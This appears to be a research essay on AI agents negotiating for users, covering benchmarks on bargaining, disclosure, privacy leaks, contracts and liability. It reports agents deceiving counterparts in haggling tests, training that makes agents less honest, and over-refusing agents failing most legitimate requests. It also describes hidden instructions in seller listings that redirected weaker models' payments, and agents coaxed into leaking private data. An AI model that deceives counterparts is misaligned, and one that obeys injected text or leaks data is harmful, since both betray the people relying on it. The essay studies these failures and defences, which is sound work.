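Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain aggressively. One wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less, and sellers who gave them weren't significantly more likely to sell.

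The agents hadn't ignored their instructions. One participant asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. Such instructions probably changed the tone of the messages and little else, because the prices an agent would accept came from the interview and its judgment of when to hold out came from the model. But people chose their own instructions, so this wasn't a controlled test. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents does affect results.

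Instructions about delay, unlike a request to be tough, change which offers an agent should accept. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for its patience. At 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90% of the same deal now, and at 0.4 it is worth 40%. In the negotiations between OpenAI's models, patient buyers facing impatient sellers won about 67% of the profit, while impatient buyers facing patient sellers won about 26%. Patience affected the split more than any other factor in the study.

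This could help Ana. She can't wait past Friday, but a round of bargaining between agents takes seconds, so her assistant can hold out for many rounds before then. Liang and Xu also distinguish what a principal actually loses by waiting from the patience she gives her agent, but in their tests both agents knew both numbers. A broker's agent that doesn't know how patient Ana's assistant is might respond differently, and if it learns about the clinic appointment, it may hold out too.

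### Choosing among many sellers

Competition between brokers was the best reason to expect that a chain would cost Ana less than the simple calculations suggest, but it protects her only if her assistant compares their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents represented customers who wanted a meal or work on their homes, and service agents represented restaurants and contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay.

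Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If a meal costs $20 on average, it is worth $40 to the customer, and buying it for $18 gives a utility of $22. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the utility is minus $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of the utilities over all purchases.

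When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare. When they had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored amenities. So agents that talk to each other can learn useful things that aren't on a price list.

But longer lists of search results made the assistants do worse. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary of the research, adds that most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its welfare score still fell from 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues suspect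 that extra conversations with unsuitable businesses cluttered the assistants' working memory and made a poor proposal more likely to arrive early.

Depending on the model and the type of business, assistants chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a proposal an advantage of 10 to 30 times, though the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, was only 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). These rates don't show how much the customers lost, because taking the first proposal does no harm if the others are no better.

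Ana could lose a lot by accepting the first quote. Suppose brokers' quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere between €600 and €900. The first to arrive will average €750, the lowest of three €675, and the lowest of ten about €627. An assistant that asks ten brokers and takes the first answer will pay about €123 more, on average, than one that waits for all ten. If the brokers know that assistants do this, they have no reason to quote low, so they will spend on faster replies and quote the most the assistant will accept.

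### Whether newer models still take the first offer

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models, so the figure of 10 to 30 times may be out of date. In a related test, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in New York. Five, all small or old, picked the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to differences between the hotels. But the test showed the options side by side, and comparing two hotels on a page is easier than turning down one offer to wait for another that may never come.

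The problem persists where agents have to decide when to stop looking. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents in online shops that steer them towards certain products, finds that failed attempts often end after the agent has compared only a few visible options. The agents were about as likely to say they had searched enough when they had missed the best product as when they had found it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how marketing influences AI shoppers, also reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first. Current assistants therefore probably still stop too early, even if the bias is milder than in 2025. If so, the order in which a marketplace shows its sellers would matter too.

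The evidence on opening prices is less consistent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models on the sale of a camera. A higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price, and buyers paid less when they made the first offer. Liang and Xu found almost no advantage in going first: buyers won 54.1% of the profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. It is still reasonable for Ana's assistant to make the first offer, though the benefit will probably be small.

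Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, spreading rumours about competitors, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their own descriptions. The strongest models mostly resisted. Some older and smaller ones sent all their payments to the business with the hidden instructions, and fake awards and reviews also misled the smallest. Customers with weaker assistants were again the ones who lost money, though results for individual models go out of date quickly and cheats will adapt.

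### Losses that the principal can't see

Bansal and colleagues attribute the welfare losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives, so more loyal agents would not have prevented the losses. In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues, the assistants fell short in individual capability. If the broker's agent is more capable than Ana's assistant, the broker gets part of what the assistant fails to win.

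There are €250 between the broker's costs and Ana's limit. If her assistant wins 41.9% of that, as GPT-5-mini did when it bought from an equally capable model, she pays about €795. If it wins 35.2%, as GPT-5-mini did when it bought from GPT-5.2, she pays €812. These shares come from a different kind of negotiation, so the €17 difference is only an illustration. But both prices are well below her limit, and the assistant can truthfully report that it negotiated hard and saved her money. She could see the loss only if she knew what the broker would have accepted or what a better assistant would have paid.

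Part of the cost may also come from how the assistant weighs price against quality. In Kireyev's test, which involved no bargaining, the average price of the hotels chosen for identical tasks ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Microsoft's small model Phi-4 Mini. Some models gave more weight to price and others to quality. If Ana hasn't said how she would trade a cheaper translation against a more careful one, her assistant has to decide for her, and the decision may depend on which model it runs on. She could easily mistake the resulting price for the market price.

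Ana has too few jobs to detect the difference by comparing assistants. If prices typically vary by €60 from one translation to the next for unrelated reasons, she would need about 200 jobs with each of two assistants to detect a gap of €17 reliably. A broker that handles thousands of jobs a month could run the same comparison on its own agents within weeks and keep whichever earned it the most.

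## How much an agent should reveal about its principal

What an assistant tells the other side also affects the deal it gets. Ana's assistant didn't tell the broker about the clinic visit, which protected Ana on price and kept her mother's health private, but also meant the translation agent didn't know that the drug doses mattered most. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value discovery, in which information helps agents find a better deal, from value capture, in which it helps one of them take more of the gains.

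### Three levels of disclosure

Suppose the assistant has three options. It can describe only the job, which is to translate 400 pages by Friday. It can add the purpose, explaining that a doctor will rely on the medical pages, that doses matter most and that the translator should leave a gap where a word is illegible. Or it can tell the broker's agent everything, including the Monday appointment and Ana's limit.

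A usable translation is worth €1,000 to Ana and an unusable one is worth nothing. She pays either way, because she only finds out at the clinic. Her average gain is therefore

chance of a usable translation × €1,000 − price.

With invented but plausible numbers, the options compare as follows.

| What the assistant reveals | Chance of a usable translation | Price | Ana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
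| The job | 80% | €700 | €100 |
| The job and its purpose | 92% | €740 | €180 |
| Everything | 96% | €880 | €80 |

Revealing the purpose is worth €120 to Ana and raises the price by €40. Revealing the rest helps the translation firm plan around the appointment, which is worth another €40, but it raises the price by €140. Ana therefore does best if her agent reveals only the purpose.

If competition keeps the price below €780 even when the broker knows everything, Ana's assistant should tell it everything. At €770, for example, Ana gains €190. But if she would pay more than €80 to keep the broker from learning about her mother's illness, the assistant should describe only the job.

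The assistant can often separate the purpose from the deadline and the limit, because the purpose mostly affects quality while the other two mostly affect the price. It could ask for the medical pages by Friday and the marriage certificate a week later. The translation firm would then know which to translate first without being told about a clinic.

A seller's agent may not profit from knowing the buyer's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over groceries such as rice and soap. When neither side knew the other's limit, a buyer using Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the gains from the deal. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer kept 70%. The buyer's share rose by 15 to 18 percentage points with every model, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. The informed agents made concessions towards the uninformed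 agents' extreme opening offers.

Ana's assistant shouldn't count on this, because the goods cost a few dollars and nobody had trained these five models to bargain. A broker could train its agent to use what it learns. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* already describes sellers that practise getting buyers to reveal their hidden budgets over several messages.

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models and found that the effect of disclosure depends on the model and the task. In one test, two agents traded two goods. Each agent knew either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued them. Knowing exact values lowered the joint gains of two GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised those of two Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1% to 85.6%. In markets where one GPT-6 Sol agent had more room to exploit the other, knowing exact values led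 the first to gain 11.1 points and the other to lose 22.5. But with ten goods, it raised the joint gains for nine of the ten models, because good trades were harder to find. Ana's 400 pages have different priorities, so they are probably closer to the ten goods, which is a reason to tell the translation agent a lot about the pages but not to reveal her limit.

### What the two sides can believe

The assistant also has to decide how far to believe the broker's agent. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the sender and receiver of such a message want different things, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

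Suppose the broker's agent can tell how many of the 400 pages need a human translator, while the assistant considers every number from 0 to 400 equally likely. Ana wants human translation for exactly the pages that need it, but the broker wants to sell her 20 more pages than that. The broker's bias is 20/400, or 1/20. In the standard version of the model, each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number of pages chosen and the number it wants.

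An exact figure isn't credible here. If the assistant believed exact figures, the broker's agent would report 120 pages when the true number was 100. An assistant that expected this would subtract 20, so the agent would report 140, and so on. Vague messages can still be honest, because exaggerating to the next message up would lead to a far larger sale than even the broker wants. The most informative set of vague messages has three.

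| Message | Pages that need a human | Pages the assistant buys |
|---|---|---|
| "A few" | 0 to 53 | 27 |
| "Some" | 53 to 187 | 120 |
| "Many" | 187 to 400 | 293 |

If 40 pages need a human, the broker would like to sell 60. It sells 27 if its agent says "a few" and 120 if its agent says "some". Since 27 is 33 too few and 120 is 60 too many, the agent truthfully says "a few". At the boundary of 53 pages, the broker would like to sell 73, which is equally far from 27 and 120, so it has no preference between the two messages.

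Each range has to be longer than the one before by four times the bias, or 80 pages, to keep this balance at every boundary. Four ranges would need at least 0 + 80 + 160 + 240 = 480 pages, more than the 400 available. With a bias of 1/4, the broker wants to sell 100 pages too many, and the second range would have to be 400 pages longer than the first. That leaves no room for a first range, so the broker's agent can't say anything informative. The assistant should ignore the agent and buy 200 pages.

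The same limit applies to the assistant's own messages. Ana and the broker want opposite things on price, so "she can't pay more than €700" conveys nothing, since every assistant would say it. Their interests mostly coincide on which pages matter most, so the broker's agent has no reason to doubt that the doses come first.

Offers reveal more than talk because the other side can accept them. Liang and Xu found that buyers who knew demand was high made different opening offers from buyers who knew it was low, so a seller could learn something from the opening offer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* had to fix every buyer's opening offer at 25–30% of the list price so that sellers couldn't immediately identify the rich buyers. An assistant that keeps Ana's limit secret but opens at €850 still reveals much about that limit.

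### Information that can't be taken back

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer can't tell what the information is worth without seeing it, but once he has seen it, he no longer needs to pay. The usual example is an inventor who has to explain her invention to get funding. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that the knowledge can't be "unshared" afterwards.

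Ana's assistant has a similar problem with her mother's records, though Ana isn't selling them. A translation agent can't give a reliable quote without seeing the doctor's handwriting, and any agent that sees the pages can keep a copy. If the broker's agent sends the pages to fifty translation agents for quotes, forty-nine companies that don't get the job may still have the records.

To judge which of these disclosures are acceptable, the assistant needs a test other than price. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may reasonably share with a physician but wouldn't expect to reach a loan officer.

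Ana's mother gave these details to her doctors so that they could treat her. A translator who prepares them for the next doctor serves that purpose, but a firm that trains a model on them doesn't. If the firm offered €100 off in return for keeping the pages, the calculation above would favour accepting, but accepting would violate contextual integrity. The norm also protects Ana's mother, who isn't the assistant's principal, so an assistant could disclose too much even if it did exactly what Ana wanted.

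### What agents disclose in tests

In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) tested how well assistants apply such norms. They gave each assistant access to an invented person's emails, medical history, calendar and finances, and asked it to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance with the help of a company's agent. The company's agent asked for private details and gave a plausible reason each time. For example, it asked about a client's retirement plans, saying this would help it find a suitable house. The test included 611 such attempts across 12 invented people.

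On the travel tasks, these attempts succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5 and 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 also completed more of the required parts of the plan, 96.6% compared with 83.1%. But models that do the job well leak at different rates. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95.2% of the required parts and leaked in 55.8% of attempts.

Gomaa and colleagues sorted the private details by their relevance to the task. With Claude Sonnet 4, attempts to get irrelevant details succeeded 58–72% of the time. For details the company needed only in summary, the rate was 91–94%. An estate agent might need to know that a family needs a guest room, but not who visits, how often or from where. Ana's assistant has to make this kind of distinction for nearly all the information it has.

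The company's agent in *ConVerse* was trying to extract secrets. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) studied negotiations without an attacker. Three to seven agents, each with private facts that affected the outcome, had to agree on something such as a budget. GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of its private facts when nobody had told it which were private, and 25.0% when it had explicit instructions to protect them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 56.0% and 50.7%. Most of these leaks were hints rather than full disclosures.

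The instructions lowered the rate of unanimous agreement from 13.5% to 9.2% for GPT-4 agents and from 7.9% to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These tasks were hard for every model, so the rates are weak evidence about a simple purchase, but they suggest that secrecy makes agreement harder.

An agent that recognises information as private may still disclose it. An earlier dataset of the same name, *MAGPIE* (2025), found that GPT-4o wrongly classed private data as shareable 25.2% of the time. In conversation, the model disclosed private information in 59.9% of cases, despite instructions not to.

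*Loose Lips* (Sharma et al.) reports leak rates that look much lower, from about 0.8% to 4.7%. But it counted the share an agent leaked of all the facts it should have withheld, whereas *ConVerse* counted how often an agent gave up one particular fact when asked for it. Each person had about 147 facts on file. If 100 of them were inappropriate to share, a rate of 4.7% would mean about five leaks in a single conversation. Leakage rose by up to three times when conversations went from one turn to six, and models that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. The models tested were small ones that anyone can download, so the figures may not apply to commercial assistants.

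Agents that refuse to talk leak less but fail to carry out more legitimate requests. Li and Shi tested models on cases they wrote after they had finished training their own. The more selective models leaked a secret in 18% of trials and failed to carry out a legitimate request in 9%. The models that refused too much leaked in only 1%, but failed legitimate requests in 82%. Li and Shi tried instructions and training, and each reduced one failure but increased the other. They also counted subtler leaks, such as telling a buyer that the seller "seems pretty motivated", which weakens the seller's position without stating any fact from her instructions. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that make calls for customers.

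All these leak rates come from small models or from models released in 2025 or earlier. Current assistants may well leak less, but nobody seems to have published the same tests on them.

### Ways to limit disclosure

The simplest remedy is to reveal information in stages. Ana's assistant could ask for quotes on 400 pages by Friday, agree on a price, and explain the purpose afterwards. In the example above, it would pay €700 for a 92% chance of a usable translation, which leaves Ana with €220 on average, more than any of the three original options.

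This works only if the price stays the same. Once the broker's agent learns that the pages are medical, it can claim that medical work costs extra, and by then it may be too late for the assistant to find someone else. The broker may also have already hired a cheap translation firm that can't handle medical terms. Staging only delays the disclosure of the records themselves, since whoever translates them has to read them.

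Erdogan and colleagues found some support for starting with little information. When they let agents exchange twelve messages instead of two, GPT-5.1's joint gains rose by 30.6 points if the agents started with the least information, but by only 2.8 points if they started with exact values. Agents can apparently get much of what they need by asking. But *Loose Lips* found that longer conversations leak more, so the assistant should answer specific questions rather than chat.

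Another option is to put filters between the agents. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) built two in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. One replaces personal data with a less precise version before the assistant sees it, so a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an age becomes "adult". This filter never receives the other agent's messages, so they can't make it release more. The other filter converts incoming messages into fixed fields, such as price and date, which leave no place for flattery or false urgency. A conventional program checks each field before the message reaches the assistant.

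Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters on *ConVerse*. On the travel tasks, they reduced leaks sharply with every model.

| Assistant's model | Leaks without filters | Leaks with filters | Plan completed without filters | Plan completed with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 7.8% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 9.2% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 7.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
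| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 96.2% |

Two of the models completed more of the plan with the filters on, perhaps because they had less irrelevant material. So doing a job well doesn't always require leaking more, and part of the trade-off in the other tests probably came from the models misjudging what the job needed.

The filters need rules for each type of task, though, and the researchers derived theirs partly from attacks in the same benchmark. Fixed fields can also lose information that matters. A form without a field for "leave a gap rather than guess" would drop that instruction, just as the broker's order form dropped Ana's words about reuse. The travel rules pass on budgets as ranges, but a broker who learns that Ana's budget is €800–900 still knows not to quote €700. A filter also can't make the records themselves less precise, because a translator needs the exact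 dose.

The filters have to cover every message between agents, because checking only the final result misses most of the leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found private data in 27.2% of the final outputs of systems with several agents. When it also counted the agents' messages to each other and their shared memory, the figure was 68.9%. In those tests, the messages stayed within one system, but in Ana's chain they go to other companies.

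Sealed computation addresses Arrow's paradox more directly. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both sides send agents into a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The agents can inspect the information there and negotiate. The system releases the information and the payment together if they agree, and releases nothing if they don't. Limits on what the buyer's agent may spend and on what the seller's agent may accept keep the damage small when an agent makes a mistake.

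With this arrangement, fifty translation agents could look at the handwriting and quote a price, and the forty-nine that didn't get the job would keep nothing. But the protection ends when the winner receives the pages, as the deal requires. The translation firm could run its model inside the sealed environment too, but a human translator who helps with the handwriting would still see the pages. The scheme also relies on the hardware being secure and on both sides trusting the software that runs on it.

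The most familiar remedy is a legal promise of confidentiality. Unlike a filter, it can cover human translators and everything that happens after the pages are sent. But a firm can still break the promise, and Ana would have trouble finding out, because a model trained on her mother's records looks much like any other. Even if she won damages, the firm couldn't unlearn what it knew. The promise also has to bind every subcontractor, and they all have to interpret it the same way. Nor does it protect Ana on price, since a broker can keep her deadline confidential and still charge her more because of it.

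Her assistant will probably need several of these remedies at once, and it could also divide the pages so that no single agent sees them all.

### Whether the assistant may mislead

The assistant could get Ana a lower price by lying to the broker's agent, saying that she is in no hurry and has a quote for €680. A duty of candour, like the one in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, forbids false claims on a principal's behalf, but many people think that bluffing is part of haggling and that both sides expect it. An assistant that never bluffs might also do badly against agents that do.

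Current agents do mislead. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, another model rated the honesty of the agents that knew both limits, on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

These agents misled the other side but still got the smaller share of the gains. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to earn more, the agents became better at bargaining and less honest. Training both sides together lowered their total gains. A developer could therefore make an assistant dishonest just by rewarding it for good prices.

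Lies can also fail because the other agent notices them. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even split.

For Ana, the practical case against lying is strong. If the broker's agent believes she is in no hurry, it may put her medical pages at the back of the queue. If it doesn't, the lie gains her nothing, and the agent may also doubt what the assistant says about the doses. An assistant also represents many people at once, so a lie told for Ana can damage its other customers' credibility. The people on the other side, who may be running an honest business, have a reasonable claim not to be deceived, even though they aren't owed her secrets.

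The assistant can withhold information by declining to discuss Ana's limit or her plans. True statements that create a false impression are a harder case. "She's happy to wait another week for the marriage certificate" is true and helps the translation firm plan. But if the broker's agent asks whether Ana can wait and gets only this answer, it may conclude that nothing is urgent. An assistant that wants other agents to trust what it says should also avoid misleading them this way, and should say that it won't discuss her schedule.

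Refusing to answer can also reveal information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, distinguishes cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, silence is revealing. If honest assistants say "there's no rush" whenever it's true and decline to answer otherwise, a broker learns that a refusal means a deadline. To keep deadlines private, the assistant therefore has to refuse every time, even when Ana has no deadline and saying so would have got her a lower price.

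## What contracts and liability law can carry

The value to Ana of a legal promise about her mother's records depends on its wording and on the wealth of whoever made it.

### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call a contract *complete* if it fixes what each side must do and receive in every situation that could arise. Contracts are nearly always incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The deal doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

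Contracts have gaps partly because people can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether a party kept them. A party may also leave a gap on purpose, because raising the subject would reveal something it wants to keep private. Ana's assistant did this when it didn't tell the broker about the clinic visit, and so couldn't ask for a clause covering a translation that isn't ready for Monday's appointment. AI agents can draft a hundred clauses in seconds, which makes drafting faster but doesn't remove the other causes of gaps.

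People get by with incomplete contracts because norms and courts fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, both rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She would feel bad about breaking it, her employer could charge her for it or fire her, and a court would probably take the employer's side. Her contract in effect includes a term about vases, which both sides could have predicted.

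Suppose an agent is hired to translate medical records, and one prescription lists a dose ten times higher than on every other page. The contract asks for a faithful translation, so the agent can copy the number and move on. A conscientious human translator would add a note, and today's language models know enough about medicine and good manners to do the same. But a human translator could also lose wages or have to pay damages for leaving the note out. When an agent does the work, only its owner faces those losses, and the owner decides how much effort the agent spends on such notes. An implied contract term requiring them therefore works only if the owner stands to lose something by ignoring it.

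### What the assistant can put in writing

Ana's assistant can write much of what she wants into contract terms, including several things she never said. These terms range from easy to check, near the top of the table, to hard to check, near the bottom.

| What Ana wants | A term the assistant could write | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 pages by Friday for at most €900 | The same words | Delivery time and invoice |
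| Her mother's name spelled one way | A list of names with their spellings | A search of the text |
| Medical pages first if time runs short | An order of delivery | Delivery times |
| Correct doses | Every number must match the original | A second translator, for a fee |
| A gap instead of a guess | Illegible words must be marked | An expert can compare the pages, but a lucky guess looks like a good reading |
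| A careful review | A second party must read every page | Reading leaves little trace |
| No reuse | No use beyond this job, including training | An inspection of each firm's systems |
| Good sense in cases nobody foresaw | "Reasonable care" | A court decides afterwards |

Attaching a penalty to every term that is easy to check could make the translation worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that nobody can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving. If Ana's contract deducts €100 for each day of delay, the translation agent has a reason to guess at illegible words to finish on time. She might do better with a smaller penalty.

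A contract can also settle who decides in situations its other terms don't cover. The assistant could require the broker's agent to stop and ask whenever something unexpected comes up, which would leave the decision with the assistant, the agent that knows most about Ana's wishes. But an agent two links further down the chain would have to notice the problem first, and each question takes time that Ana may not have before Friday.

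### Three ways to pass on "no reuse"

Suppose the assistant gets "no reuse, including for training" into its contract with the broker. The translation firm keeps the pages anyway and sells them as data. A health insurer learns of the mother's illness and refuses to cover her, and Ana has to pay €20,000 in medical bills. The broker is worth €5,000, while the translation firm could pay the whole sum. Assume, generously, that Ana can prove all of this.

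In the weakest arrangement, the broker promises Ana only that it won't reuse the pages itself. It has kept that promise, so it owes her nothing. The translation firm promised confidentiality to the broker, and under the doctrine of *privity*, normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so Ana recovers nothing under that contract either.

A *flow-down clause* would oblige the broker to put the same term into its own contracts. The translation firm would then receive Ana's words instead of a ticked box marked "confidential", and could no longer say it had misunderstood. This probably makes the harm less likely, but if the harm still happens, Ana may recover nothing. The broker passed the term on as promised, so it hasn't broken its contract with her. The firm has broken its contract with the broker, but the broker has lost nothing and has little reason to sue. Ana would be better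 off if the broker had forgotten the clause, because she could then recover up to €5,000 from the broker.

The assistant can fix this by requiring one more sentence that gives the customer who owns the documents a right to enforce the term. English law has allowed this since 1999, and American courts similarly let a contract's intended beneficiaries sue. Ana could then claim the full €20,000 from the translation firm, if she can find out which firm it is.

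In the third arrangement, the broker accepts liability for everyone below it. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Ana wouldn't need to know which firm failed, or that the translation firm exists. The broker would owe her €20,000, but it has only €5,000, and she would get less than that if it had other creditors. If the broker had also used a flow-down clause, it could claim the €20,000 from the translation firm and pass it on to her. Its claim would be much weaker if its order form had only the word "confidential".

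| What the broker agrees to | Who has broken a promise to Ana | The most she recovers | With the broker insured for €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to reuse the pages itself | Nobody | €0 | €0 |
| To pass the term on, which it does | Nobody | €0 | €0 |
| To pass the term on, with a right for Ana to enforce it | The translation firm | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| To answer for everyone below it | The broker | €5,000 | €20,000 |

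The other option at a firebreak is to stop and ask. Ana might get a message that the only translation firm available this week won't promise to delete her pages. If she agreed, she would knowingly bear the risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many such requests start to approve them out of habit, so this works best for a few serious decisions.

### What insurance would change

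Liability insurance pays only when the insured party is liable, so it doesn't help Ana in the first two rows of the table. It helps most at the firebreak, where the broker owes the money but doesn't have it. If one job in 1,000 led to a proven claim of €20,000, an insurer would pay out €20 per job on average and charge the broker somewhat more. Ana would probably pay most of that premium through a higher price, which seems reasonable on a job worth €850.

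Insurance can also change how careful the broker is. Suppose the broker could spend €10 per job to check the translation firm's data practices, which would remove the risk entirely and prevent €20 of harm per job on average. An uninsured broker can't lose more than the €5,000 it has, so the risk costs it only €5 per job and it skips the check. An insurer faces the full €20, and it can require the check or charge more to brokers that skip it.

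If the insurer can't tell which brokers do the check, insurance reduces their incentive to do it, because an insured broker no longer risks even its own €5,000. Policies also often exclude deliberate breaches and sometimes exclude losses caused by AI. Ana's assistant should therefore ask whether the broker has a policy and what it covers. A bond or money held in escrow could serve a similar purpose.

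Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to cover people for harm that other safeguards fail to prevent. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, describes a proposal to make insurance compulsory for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Ana's loss is far too small for such a scheme. Compulsory car insurance is a closer parallel, since it exists largely because ordinary drivers can't pay for the harm they might cause.

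### Agents and subagents in law

If the law regarded the translation firm as working for Ana, she wouldn't need a special clause to bring a claim against it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the main summary of American agency law, agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). The word "person" includes companies but not software. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that under the Restatement a computer program is merely an instrument of whoever uses it. So when the broker's agent hires the translation agent, in law the broker has hired the translation firm.

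It is hard for owners to escape liability by blaming their AI agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot wrongly promising a customer a discount, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument. A company that supplies AI may itself be its customer's legal agent, however. Dickinson Wright describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the supplier of a hiring system had acted as the employer's agent.

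Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a *subagent* is someone whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for its principal. The subagent owes duties to both the principal and the agent, and the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the broker were Ana's agent and the translation firm its subagent, the firm would owe her loyalty directly, and the broker would be responsible to her for the firm's work even without a contract clause saying so. Under California Civil Code § 2351, a properly appointed subagent also represents the principal, but the original agent is not responsible to outsiders, such as the clinic, for the subagent's acts.

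The broker is probably a supplier, though, rather than Ana's agent. Like a shop, it sells a finished product at its own price and risk, and she has no control over how it does the work. The firms it hires are its own suppliers. A broker that bought translations in her name for a fixed fee would be more likely to count as her agent. Brokers write their own terms and can choose the arrangement with fewer duties, although a court can look at the real relationship rather than the label.

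An agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has conveyed to it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss says that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss doesn't mention cost, and the assistant picks a courier that charges $150 when others charge $100 and $75. She had authority to choose that courier only if she could reasonably believe that her boss would want her to.

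The same test fills gaps in Ana's request. Since the clinic requires a second party to review the translation, it is reasonable to believe that she accepts at least two outside firms, but much less reasonable to believe that she accepts firms that train on medical records. However, the test requires a human or a company that can hold beliefs, and Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software. They suggest using agency law to specify which harms to avoid, and they find that current computer science lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest.

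Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would remove some of this uncertainty. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft bars a company that provides AI agents from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. It also imposes duties of loyalty and care that no contract can waive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The consent rule would require Ana's permission before her assistant's authority is passed to another agent. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the broker's choice of a supplier.

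### Contracts that no human read

Agents can bind their users even when nobody reads the terms. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knows what they agreed to. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but requires that the electronic agent's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. The state act also lets an individual undo some mistakes she makes while dealing with another party's software. This rule covers her own mistakes, so it probably doesn't help if her assistant made the mistake.

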